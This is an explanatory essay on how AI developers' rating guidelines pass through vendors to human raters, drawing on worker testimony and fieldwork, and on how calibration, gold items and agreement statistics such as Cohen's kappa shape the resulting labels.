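Facebook's lost guidance became public because the Oversight Board could ask the company to explain a decision. No comparable body reviews AI rating projects, so outsiders learn how a developer's instructions reach its raters mainly from the workers. Journalists interview them, unions survey them, and a few academics have sat beside them as they worked. Much of this testimony concerns pay and insecurity, but it also covers whether raters learn what a rule is for and whether anyone listens when they doubt it, both of which directly affect labels.

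### Who employs a rater

OpenAI's researchers could talk to the InstructGPT contractors in a chat room, even though outside firms had supplied the contractors. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports that two companies can separate Google's engineers from the people who rate its chatbot, Gemini. The study is by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers that belongs to the Communications Workers of America. Google hires GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of the Japanese firm Hitachi. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself, and at least seven staffing firms, including Digitive, employ others.

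Google uses other vendors too. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate of up to 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten contractors, which comes from someone who works with GlobalLogic's raters. Google doesn't publish the number, and GlobalLogic declined to comment.

Online platforms form a different kind of chain. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) describe a large technology company that has people rate search results on its own internal platform, under its own instructions, but recruits them through another firm's platform. Brokers such as Mercor similarly recruit specialists, as in Project Lily. A chain can also grow without the developer changing anything. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) found that an annotation company sometimes passes part of a project to another annotation company when the project is too big for its own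 staff.

The company at the top usually treats the workers as somebody else's employees. When raters employed by Appen, an Australian vendor, complained about their pay, Google said that its suppliers manage all employment terms, according to NPR's *Google's ghost workers are demanding to be seen by the tech giant* (2023). After more than 200 contractors working on Gemini and other Google AI products lost their jobs in 2025, Google said they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, "not Alphabet", Google's parent company (Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*, citing WIRED).

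Social media companies used the same arrangement earlier. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, found that vendors employed the overwhelming majority of the about 15,000 people who then moderated Facebook and Instagram. Outsourcing saved money and let Facebook hire quickly. Sarah Roberts, who studies moderation at UCLA, told Barrett that it also gave companies "plausible deniability". Barrett thought the vendors' often chaotic workplaces led to worse moderation decisions, partly because moderators spent so much time disputing their quality reviewers' rulings. He recommended that the platforms employ moderators directly and double their number.

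Barrett also reports Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 admission that moderators get more than one case in ten wrong. That figure doesn't show that outsourcing causes the errors, because Facebook's own employees might have done no better with the same rules and 30 seconds per post.

### What each person knows about the purpose

Milagros Miceli and her colleagues did the most detailed fieldwork on this question. In 2019 they spent several weeks at two companies that label images for clients, one with about 200 workers in Buenos Aires and a much smaller one in Sofia. They recorded 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger annotation companies in other countries and with engineers in Berlin who use labeled images.

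In one project in Sofia, annotators outlined each damaged area in photographs of cars and classified the type and severity of the damage. Eva, the company's founder, believed the client was building an app for insurers, but she wasn't certain. Ali chose the annotators, briefed them and reviewed their work every day, but he knew nothing about the product. He hadn't asked, because the client's instructions normally contained everything the team needed. Eva explained those instructions in English, and Ali translated them into Arabic for annotators who needed it.

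Ali was probably right about most photographs. But if a car has a fresh dent beside an old patch of rust, an annotator who knows that an insurer will use the labels might outline only the dent, while one told to mark damage might outline both. Fuller thought people couldn't apply a rule properly without knowing its purpose, and the annotators on this project had only the rule's wording and the example pictures.

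A vendor may not be free to tell workers all it knows about a client's project. Miceli and Posada studied a Buenos Aires company they call Alamo, where a client asked workers to photograph their own identity documents and make fake versions, so that software could learn to spot forgeries. The request made the workers uneasy, but their managers had signed a confidentiality agreement and had to reassure them without revealing much about the client's idea.

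Raters on chatbot projects often know more than the annotators in Sofia did. GlobalLogic's raters, for instance, know they work on Google's products. But a lot still goes unexplained. One Digitive worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that nobody gave straight answers about what the company was measuring or why.

### Work that raises no questions

Another client of the Sofia company wanted faces labeled by sex, age and ethnicity to train facial recognition for mobile phones. The researchers thought the task was very subjective and repeatedly asked the annotators how they did it. Ali, surprised by the question, zoomed in on a face to show how he judged a woman's age and said, "Everything is clear!" No annotator had brought him a question about the project.

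The instructions offered seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, and none of the labels clearly fits most people from there. An annotator had to decide whether a face like her brother's was "Caucasian", and a colleague could have decided differently without either of them noticing. Ali also gave the minimum age for "woman" as 15, although the client had written 16. This was a small slip in his second or third language, but it shows how an instruction can change slightly while still seeming obvious to everyone.

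On Eva's project, annotators asked no questions because each had found some reading of the instructions that felt natural. A vendor may mistake a lack of questions for evidence that its instructions are clear.

### How doubts move up

In Buenos Aires, Elisabeth, who reviewed other annotators' labels, said she tried to answer their questions first, then asked the team leader, who asked the quality department, which asked the client. The client had the final say. The researchers found that annotators at both companies mostly settled doubts by asking a superior and seldom by discussing them with each other.

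Miceli and colleagues don't count the questions that reached the client, but the number falls quickly when questions pass through several levels of review. If annotators raised 80 questions, and the reviewer, the team leader and the quality department each settled half of those they received, ten would reach the client. The vendor would have decided the other 70, and the client might never learn that anyone was unsure about them.

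Vendors also have a commercial reason not to ask clients many questions. Anna, an intern assessing the Sofia company's social impact, suspected that clients prefer "an outsourcing company that doesn't ask too many questions". Cognizant's managers in Phoenix apparently worried about this too.

The workers were nevertheless trying hard to do what the client wanted. Nati, a quality analyst in Buenos Aires, had to help a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a gas station, with no guidance from the client. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," she said. Elisabeth said she had been sure of her interpretation on an earlier project until the client corrected it, and she concluded that she "had been wrong all along".

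This complicates the claim that models learn raters' interpretations of a policy instead of the policy. The annotators in these companies labeled according to their guess about what the client meant, not their own opinions. They took on the role that Coyne calls extension so completely that Elisabeth treated a disagreement as her own error, even though the instructions had seemed to support her. If Ben worked there, he might pass "Hurting people is wrong" because he believed the developer wanted a moral chatbot, whatever he thought of moralizing himself. The developer could easily correct that guess if it knew about it.

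The evidence comes from two firms that mostly labeled images. Whether a car door is scratched is less open to interpretation than whether a chatbot's response is "harmful", so people who rate those responses may rely on their own views more often than these annotators did.

### Platforms where nobody answers

Miceli and Posada extended the research between 2019 and 2021. They collected 210 instruction documents from Alamo and three platforms used by workers in Venezuela, and conducted 55 interviews, 41 with workers, 6 with managers and 8 with people who commission the work. At Alamo, workers' concerns passed through several managers and rarely reached the client. Platform workers had no way to send the client feedback.

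Gonzalo, who worked on one of the platforms, had trouble labeling "hateful speech" in social media posts. The instructions contained many examples, but the posts he saw were less simple, and he had to judge the context himself. He expected the client not to count "kick the latinos out" as hate, although a Latino reader would. If he followed his own reading, the client would mark his work as wrong.

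So Gonzalo learned what the client meant mostly through rejections, without an explanation he could apply to the next post. The client learned nothing from him, though it could have found out that a Latin American reader considers the sentence hateful. Coyne thinks raters are well placed to supply this sort of evidence.

Some instructions gave workers mixed messages. One document began with "We value your individual opinion" and ended with "Judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid." A worker could read this as a request for honest, careful opinions, or she could decide that a low-quality response is one the client disagrees with. If she depends on the income, the second reading is safer, and the client receives labels that look like independent opinions but are guesses about what the client thinks.

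Several workers gave the researchers guides that colleagues had written to help one another understand tasks and finish them efficiently. These guides may be clearer than the client's English instructions, and some were in Spanish. But they also add a layer of interpretation that the workers who wrote them couldn't check with the client.

Miceli and Posada conclude that poverty and dependence on the job leave workers little choice but to obey instructions. They see bad instructions that workers are afraid to question as a bigger problem than raters who quietly replace a policy with their own values.

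### Unclear metrics and brief training in the United States

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US workers from 28 vendors about similar problems between April and July 2025, and interviewed 15 of them. Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize employed the most respondents. The respondents' work included rating search results, writing prompts and evaluating chatbot responses.

Only 14% of workers thought their employer had made the metrics for remaining in good standing completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. As for training, 15% found it highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective.

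The best-known finding, that 87% regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training, is stronger than the detailed answers support. In those answers, 20% said this happened several times a day, 26% several times a week and 37% at least once a month, for a total of 83%. The 87% seems to be everyone except the 13% who answered "never". Receiving a task outside one's training once a month is not unusual in any job, so the 46% who receive one at least several times a week are a better measure of the problem.

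The interviews suggest how this affects labels. A fact-checker in Florida described instructions that went through three or four revisions in quick succession. A former worker on the platform Outlier said that the projects were subjective "but they like to say it is objective". That worker had expertise in business, but a reviewer without it marked down one of their answers. The worker may have been right, but the vendor's score would have recorded the disagreement as an error.

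Time limits have a more direct effect. Most respondents (69%) had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short to complete the task accurately. A rater with five minutes to check a long video against the rules can watch only parts of it, and two careful raters who understand the rules the same way may disagree because they watched different parts. This is operational error in Oesterling and colleagues' sense, but better training wouldn't remove it.

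### Google's rule on skipping prompts

In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had changed an instruction for GlobalLogic's raters, who evaluated Gemini's responses. Unusually, both versions of the instruction became public, along with a worker's objection and Google's reply. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* includes all four.

The old guideline told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise", such as coding or math, to rate it. The new one read, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required a special consent form.

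One contractor asked whether the point of skipping had been "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". The old rule did serve that purpose if the skipped prompt went to a rater who knew more. But it was vague about what counted as critical expertise. A nurse asked to rate an answer about chemotherapy doses might reasonably think that she had it, or that only an oncologist did.

The new rule replaces that uncertainty with a harder one, because raters must now work out which parts they understand. Suppose a tax lawyer compares two answers about a chemotherapy dose. One is correct but dense. The other gives the wrong dose in a clear, well-organized table. He can't judge the dose, so he prefers the table for its clarity and adds his note. His label is useful if Google separates his view of the layout from the question of accuracy, but if it records only his preference, the label favors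 the answer with the wrong dose. A rater who wrongly believes he understands doses won't add the note.

Google told Engadget that raters give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. Its spokesperson said the new wording shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were to rate only what they understood. The company said the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, in aggregate, help it measure how well its systems work. It also pointed to a new benchmark for the factual accuracy of models' answers.

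This is a reasonable defense if Google measures accuracy in some other way, as OpenAI apparently does for Project Lily. Google's appeal to aggregation is weaker, because a thousand people who can't judge the dose will prefer the attractive table more reliably than one person will. The word "directly" also allows for an indirect effect, since a company that uses ratings to choose between versions of a chatbot will tend to release the one raters prefer.

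Google may have had a good reason to ban skipping that its reply didn't mention. Among workers with time limits in the 2025 survey, more than 60% said they sometimes escalated or skipped tasks because the limit was too short, and a third said they did so frequently every week. If raters skip the longest and hardest prompts, the remaining ratings will make a chatbot look better than it is. A ban would fix that, although longer time limits might have too.

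The dispute continued after the rule changed. In September 2025 the Guardian published interviews with ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* reports that they complained of working in silos and of ever tighter deadlines. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* recounts that one of them had to work on answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and pictured a person who had just received the diagnosis sitting in a car and reading her edits. Google again replied that ratings help it measure its systems and don't directly affect its models. If that's right, the raters' interpretations mainly influence how Google evaluates Gemini, and affect its training only through decisions based on those evaluations.

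### The case for vendors and experts

Developers have good reason not to manage all their raters themselves. If each rater asks one question a week and a researcher needs three minutes to answer it, forty raters, the size of the InstructGPT team, take two hours of a researcher's week. Ten thousand raters take 500 hours, which is full-time work for about twelve people. Many of the questions will be the same, so it makes sense for a vendor's managers to answer the common ones and send the rest to the researchers.

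A good manager can also help annotators understand instructions. Ali translated them for colleagues who would otherwise have struggled, and he called annotators into the office when their labels diverged. Eva argued that such meetings mattered because most labeling problems came from people interpreting requirements differently, and seldom from laziness. Annotators told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier, and the team at the gas station felt overwhelmed without them. Miceli and Posada note that many machine learning companies pay more for managed vendors than for platforms because they expect better data from specialists they can talk to directly.

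Alamo's largest client came close to direct contact with workers. Over four years it invested considerable time and money in training them, and it drafted the instructions with Alamo's project managers and team leaders, who then answered workers' questions. But workers' concerns seldom reached the client, so drafting the instructions together did more to help workers understand the client's rules than to inform the client of workers' concerns.

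Barrett wanted Facebook to stop outsourcing moderation but made a similar exception for fact-checking, which he supported outsourcing to news organizations and specialist websites because they have skills that Facebook lacks. By that standard, a developer has a stronger case for hiring doctors through a vendor to check medical answers than for hiring a vendor's general staff to decide what counts as judgmental.

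Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but expert raters are likely to need fewer explanations only when their expertise matches the task. A rater with a doctorate told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had recruited experts in biology and then, apart from one task, given them the same work as everyone else. bianet's *Humans in the machine*, published in October 2026, follows a communications specialist, calling herself Victoria, who worked for a leading AI lab through a broker. She found the onboarding isolating, with little human guidance. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and workers who ran over lost their pay for that task. The project's workforce also tripled. Her experience suggests that higher-paid raters can face the same pressure to use shortcuts, although it is only one person's account.

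### Who agrees to talk

AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their questionnaire on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints are more likely to see such a survey and to finish it. But this bias would overturn the main result on metrics only if it were very strong. If only half of all workers had unclear metrics, those workers would have to be about six times as likely to respond as the rest to produce the survey's result. If they were three times as likely, the true share would be about two-thirds. The exact percentages are less reliable, and some are inconsistent. For example, the share of independent contractors is 23% in one passage and 19% in another.

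Fieldwork has the opposite bias, because vendors that treat their workers badly or give them disorganized instructions have less reason to admit researchers. Miceli and colleagues chose companies that hire poor or vulnerable people as part of a social mission, partly because those companies were the most open to researchers. The founder of the Sofia company suggested which workers to interview. For the Venezuelan platforms, Miceli and Posada recruited people through Facebook and Discord groups and then through those people's acquaintances, which they acknowledge favors workers in the same social circles.

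Workers bound by confidentiality agreements need anonymity to protect their jobs, but it also prevents readers from connecting a complaint to a particular set of guidelines. Nobody outside the project can tell which lab Victoria worked for, or ask that lab whether its instructions had changed or its broker had relayed them incorrectly. SOMO, a Dutch research organization, cites a report that one platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action, which removes another way for guidelines to become public.

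Several news reports can also rest on the same few witnesses. Most of the recent American testimony concerns GlobalLogic. A rater named Rachael Sawyer speaks for its workers in The Nation, and a rater named Sawyer also appears in mspohr's excerpt of the Guardian article *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. These reports therefore support one another less than reports with separate witnesses would. Workers can also report some facts more reliably than others. They know what they were told and whether anyone replied, but the Florida fact-checker called their own estimate, that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work, a guess.

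Studies that look beyond workers to the rest of the subcontracting chain avoid some of these problems. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, 10 people who run annotation companies and 12 engineers who rely on labeled data. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) is based on 160 hours that a researcher spent with eight annotation teams at two centers in the summer of 2022, including the regular debriefs where managers passed on clients' new instructions and priorities. An observer who attends a debrief and then sits with the annotators can notice when a client's change never reaches their screens, which annotators who missed the change couldn't report in a survey.

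## Calibration, gold items and agreement scores

Most clients judge their raters' work by comparing labels rather than by observing the raters directly. They compare labels between raters or against answers set in advance, much as Facebook's auditors scored moderators. These comparisons are good at catching people who click at random, but far less likely to catch a team whose members have all misunderstood the same word.

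### From the screening test to removal

*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a safety dataset from Peking University, gives one of the fullest public accounts of quality control. The researchers hired AIJet Data, a labeling vendor, to label chatbot answers as harmful or harmless and rank them. AIJet selected 70 people from a pool of about 200. To qualify, a candidate had to match the research team's answers on at least 90% of a screening test.

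Some projects also use items with fixed answers to train people. For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labeled for propaganda and emotion, language experts checked the answers to about 400 texts. Fifteen candidates took an exam on 100 of them, with a pass mark of 70%, and the project chose the three best scorers. When these annotators later mislabeled one of the 400 texts, the project told them about the mistake.

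In a calibration session, raters label the same items separately and then settle their differences. The two raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of chatbots' advice, each score the same ten responses from 0 to 3 on several criteria. They discuss score gaps of two points or more, agree on how to treat recurring ambiguities, and check whether either of them consistently scores a criterion too low.

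During the main work, raters get gold items mixed in with the ordinary ones. Some are attention checks, which anyone who reads the text will get right. Others test whether raters understand the guidelines. For *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in AI graders, a more experienced team relabeled 210 items, and the ordinary raters' answers averaged 91% accuracy against theirs. Raters who repeatedly failed attention checks had to leave the task, and other raters redid their work.

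The last check is a second review. AIJet's own reviewers inspected every item, and then the researchers sampled at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sampled labels. For *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a video-based benchmark, inspectors checked 20% of each batch. If they found errors in more than 10% of the sample, a different annotator relabeled the whole batch.

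### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether 100 refusals are judgmental:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 80 refusals, so raw agreement is 80%. But two people who mostly answer "no" will often agree without reading anything, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Ana's and Ben's answers were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 0.25 × 0.15 = 3.75% of the refusals and "no" to 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75%. Chance agreement is therefore 67.5%, and kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

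kappa = (0.80 − 0.675) / (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. A rater who clicked "no" on all 100 refusals would agree with Ana on 75 of them, only five fewer than Ben did. Chance agreement would also be 75%, so kappa would be 0. According to *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), one industry standard for strong agreement is a kappa of at least 0.60, and many texts set the threshold at 0.80. Ana and Ben's kappa is below both.

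Kappa can also be very low when nothing is wrong. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a check of test materials, and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. The annotators may have been excellent, but the sample contained almost no bad pairs, so it couldn't show whether they would recognize the same ones.

Cohen's kappa compares two people who label the same items. A large project may have hundreds of raters who each label a small share, and for such projects *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recommends Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, pooled over every item with at least two labels. For Ana and Ben it also comes to about 0.38. Alpha can also account for the size of a disagreement.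 On a scale from 1 to 7, the usual version for numerical scores squares the gap, so a 6 against a 7 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 7 counts as 36. Neither statistic can use an item that only one person labeled, which rules out most of the InstructGPT comparisons.

### What a calibration session settles

Suppose Ana and Ben go over the 20 refusals on which they differed and find that 12 of them, all marked as judgmental only by Ana, contain a general moral remark like "Hurting people is wrong." If they settle on Ana's reading, Ben changes 12 labels and kappa rises to 0.79. If they settle on Ben's, Ana changes the 12 labels and kappa rises to 0.67. Kappa is lower in the second case because fewer refusals count as judgmental, which makes chance agreement higher. Raw agreement rises to 92% in both cases. The developer would see a successful session either way, although the two sets of labels would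 teach a model opposite things about moral remarks.

In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters scored five recorded sessions, then met with a moderator and agreed on how to read the ambiguous parts of the rubric. They didn't change the rubric's wording and kept only informal notes, so new raters could easily interpret the same parts differently.

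*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisors, checks whether annotators can agree from the written guideline alone. Two annotators label a pilot set, and the team revises the guideline where they disagree and repeats the pilot until agreement is stable. Two people who did not help write the guideline then label 10% of the data. If they agree with the original pair, the wording probably conveys the shared reading by itself. If they don't, some of the earlier agreement came from conversations they missed.

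Researchers can be too quick to conclude that calibration has removed the ambiguity. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), a team used about 50 pilot items to find and fix gaps in the guidelines, then had five people label each item. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, and the team inferred that the remaining disagreement didn't come from unclear guidelines. The 1% figure shows that raters weren't guessing, but it is weak evidence that the guidelines were clear. If a word has two plausible readings, five raters will split three to two or four to one, and will almost never give five different answers.

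### The reading inside a gold item

The right answer to a gold item depends on how the person who sets it reads the policy. The guidelines for *BeaverTails* treat a flat refusal as safe but rank an answer higher if it also offers advice, facts and "moral guidelines", so Ben's refusal with the moral sentence ranks above Ana's bare one. Under OpenAI's rule against judgmental refusals, Ana's would probably rank higher. If both teams made this pair a gold item, a careful rater who preferred the same refusal each time would pass one test and fail the other.

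Suppose a developer requires raters to score 85% on 50 gold items. Ten of the items depend on whether a general moral remark counts as judgmental, and the person who wrote the answer key shares Ana's reading. Ben gets those ten wrong and the other 40 right, so he scores 80% and fails. A distracted rater who shares Ana's reading but makes seven careless mistakes scores 86% and passes.

The developer could tell them apart by looking at which items they got wrong, which the total score doesn't show. A rater who made ten mistakes at random among 50 items would have about a one in ten billion chance of missing exactly those ten.

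Agreement improves once raters like Ben leave. If 55 of 100 raters share Ana's reading and 45 share Ben's, and the two groups differ only on moral remarks, which appear in 20% of the items, two raters picked at random will agree on about 90% of all labels. If the 45 fail the gold test, agreement among the rest is 100%, though the policy is no clearer. The reward model then learns that everyone dislikes moral remarks, when only a slim majority of the original raters did.

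The developer may want this if its raters are supposed to judge as its own staff would, a role Coyne calls extension, since the gold answers show them how. Even then, explaining the answer to Ben, as the MultiProSE team did with its annotators, makes more sense than losing a careful worker. But if the developer wants to know how people in general react to moral remarks, the test removes nearly half of the evidence.

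Removing raters doesn't always change the results much. For *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a separate team could exclude contractors for failed attention checks or low agreement with others, and it excluded one. Adding that person's 14 reviews back to the other 933 changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. The effect can be much larger when many raters are removed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed a sizable share of majority harm labels.

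One way to protect Ben is to leave contested items out of the test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) advises choosing gold items that have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. If people would split evenly on an item, the developer can't tell whether a rater thought about it or guessed. Without contested items, Ben would score 100%, which would reflect his care, but the test would no longer show how raters interpret "judgmental". A project could keep separate sets of clear and contested gold items, remove raters who fail the clear ones, and talk to those who fail the contested ones.

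### Published agreement figures

Two raters choosing at random between two responses will agree about half the time. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.45. A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The screened contractors therefore did not agree with one another more than the unscreened group, even though the test partly selected people for agreement with the researchers.

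*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers as poor, at about 63% on some 320 comparisons, or a kappa of roughly 0.26. But the largest reward model, trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Some of the crowdworkers' differences from the researchers may have been scattered and canceled out in training, although the model's pretraining, before it saw their choices, could also have helped. A difference that most crowdworkers shared would probably have remained.

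Recent figures for judging chatbot responses are no higher. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), new raters redid comparisons from an existing dataset. They matched the original choices 59% of the time, and the alpha among the new raters was 0.25. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well 900 chatbot responses supported users' control over their lives and decisions. The average alpha between one person and the mean of the others was 0.32. Screening doesn't necessarily help. For *HREF* (2024), researchers kept 16 of 50 candidates, each of whom had to get nine of ten easy comparisons right, but agreement on the real comparisons still ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the task type.

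Narrower questions tend to produce higher agreement scores. The two annotators in *ShiJianBench* reached weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.71 on their two scales. In *RideWay* (2026), two annotators judged how an AI agent used its tools in ride-hailing conversations. Their raw agreement was 78.3%, slightly below Ana and Ben's, but their kappa was higher, at 0.66, because chance agreement was much lower. That result comes from only 23 pairs, so a few different answers would have changed it noticeably.

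Agreement is limited even on questions that sound factual. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, had people read research papers and record how each project had recruited, trained and checked its annotators. After pilot rounds and long discussions, the readers' alpha was 0.585. The team then used a language model to extract the same information for 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often left out annotators' training, how the researchers settled disagreements, and the agreement figures. Researchers may be less willing to publish low figures, so the published ones could well overstate typical agreement.

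### Noise and real disagreement

A developer can't tell from a low kappa what to fix. Kraus and Kroll, who work at Cisco, think researchers should remove noise (mistakes and unclear instructions that hide the right label) and keep signal (disagreement that reflects raters' different beliefs and experiences).

Whether raters disagree because of error or because reasonable people differ depends on the task. If two people count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document and get different numbers, at least one of them is wrong. Sorting images into well-defined categories leaves some room for reasonable disagreement because a picture may be ambiguous. Deciding whether a sentence is sexist draws on people's own experience and beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll argue that such a question has no single correct label.

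To reduce noise, they recommend short tasks, practice rounds, and a small pilot in which researchers ask whether clearer instructions would resolve each disagreement. They also warn against trying to define a vague concept exhaustively. They cite a UCLA group that worked hard to get high agreement when classifying television programs by violence. Its coders put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed because they followed the same definition, but few viewers would have grouped the programs that way.

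Their own case study compares two filters meant to keep controversial questions away from a company's chatbot. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because both let nearly everything through and rarely blocked the same question. Kraus and Kroll took 50 questions that only the stricter filter had blocked and asked 86 people whether each needed a subjective or value-based answer. After they dropped six people who failed an attention check, alpha among the remaining 80 was 0.21. Instead of training the raters to agree, they averaged the answers, found that most leaned toward "yes", and recommended the stricter filter.

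They treated careless participants differently from dissenting ones, which a single agreement threshold would not have done. Some of the remaining disagreement may have been about the meaning of "subjective" rather than the questions, and an alpha of 0.21 is compatible with either. The same problem arises with "judgmental". OpenAI's written definition makes it look like a category that people can learn, but raters may still rely on their own experience of feeling lectured. A pilot would help, because if clarifying the wording ends the disagreement, the wording caused it.

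### Raters who use AI

Some raters have AI do the work for them. A contractor on OpenAI's projects told Cox that this was nearly the only thing that would get someone removed quickly. Another admitted to using AI this way and shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts ban using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

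Agreement scores are a poor way to detect raters who rely on a chatbot. If ten raters paste the same pair of responses into the same chatbot, their choices will probably agree more than those of ten people thinking independently. A capable chatbot would also pass many gold items. The raters would therefore look excellent, even though their labels reflected the chatbot's reading of the policy.

OpenAI's projects therefore rely on reviewers to spot suspicious work. They look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes, and tasks finished very quickly. An internal document forbids detection software such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable, and tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the rater, who could then hide the signs. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and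 ask whether they are AI, and one said the answer is usually yes.

Keeping the signs secret makes sense, but it makes it hard for an innocent rater to rebut an accusation. A rater who types fast and likes em dashes would look suspicious for both reasons. Nobody in Cox's account mentions testing reviewers on texts whose origin was known, so there is no estimate of how often they are wrong. Projects that depend on raters' own judgment have long checked it with gold items, and a similar test for reviewers would be easy to build from a mix of human and AI answers.

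Random answers are easier to detect. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that the contractor who sometimes chose at random, or picked the worst response on purpose, doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. That is roughly right when few raters do this. If careful raters prefer one response 80% of the time and 5% of raters start choosing at random, the preference falls to 78.5%, and the gap between the two scores in the reward model shrinks from about 1.39 to 1.29. The model still scores the same response higher. Someone guessing on a test like HREF's, which requires nine of ten comparisons to be right, would pass about 1% of the time. But only gold items hidden in the later work would catch someone who took the test seriously and then stopped trying.

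Large numbers of dishonest raters can reverse a result, especially if they can recognize the gold items. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) found that some workers apparently passed checks by reading information stored in the video files. With the old gold items, participants appeared to rate lightly compressed video about 1.9 points worse than the original. With new gold items that lacked this information, the researchers rejected 38.8% of submissions, and the difference fell to about 0.1, close to what they expected in theory.

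### Misreadings that a whole team shares

Raters who share a rubric can still interpret it very differently. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), five annotators scored 30 AI outputs on several criteria. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was a respectable 0.54 overall. But on whether an output stayed within the scope of the question, one annotator marked 1 of the 30 below target and another marked 13. The researchers noticed the problem because the annotators disagreed. If all five had marked only one output, agreement would have been nearly perfect, even if the rubric's writer would have marked 13.

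Ghafouri and colleagues explain that checking a rater against her own earlier answers doesn't help either. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Each can give the same answers every time, so repeated items will make all three look reliable. The researchers suggest using statistical tests to find questions that groups interpret differently, or asking raters how they understand the criteria. A developer with two vendors could run a basic version of such a test. If both teams agree on ordinary refusals, but one marks 90% of moral remarks as judgmental and the other marks 10%, the wording is a more likely cause than carelessness. The comparison would miss a mistaken reading that both vendors learned from the same training video.

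The surest check on raters' labels is for the people who wrote the policy to label some items themselves. In the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, the Peking University researchers rejected every batch of labels, although reviewers at the vendor, AIJet, had inspected the work and passed it on. The raters and researchers disagreed about how far a wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how a chatbot should treat subjects such as gun control.

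AIJet urgently asked for meetings, and over two months agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. The researchers credited much of the improvement to having raters check each answer against 14 categories of harm instead of asking them whether it was harmful. This change made the researchers' intentions easier to understand. They kept the pass mark at 90% partly because demanding complete agreement could have built more of their own biases into the data.

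This check works only to the extent that the policy writers agree with one another. Ouyang and colleagues report that in an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text, researchers agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. If one of them had set the gold answers alone, another could have failed the test.

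## How people read "harmful", "toxic" and "helpful"

Agreement scores measure how often raters differ, but not what each rater took a word to mean. Researchers can learn more about this when many people label the same items, because they can look for what people who gave the same answer have in common. Several groups have done this for "unsafe", "harmful" and "toxic", but there is less evidence on "helpful".

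### Ordinary raters and safety experts

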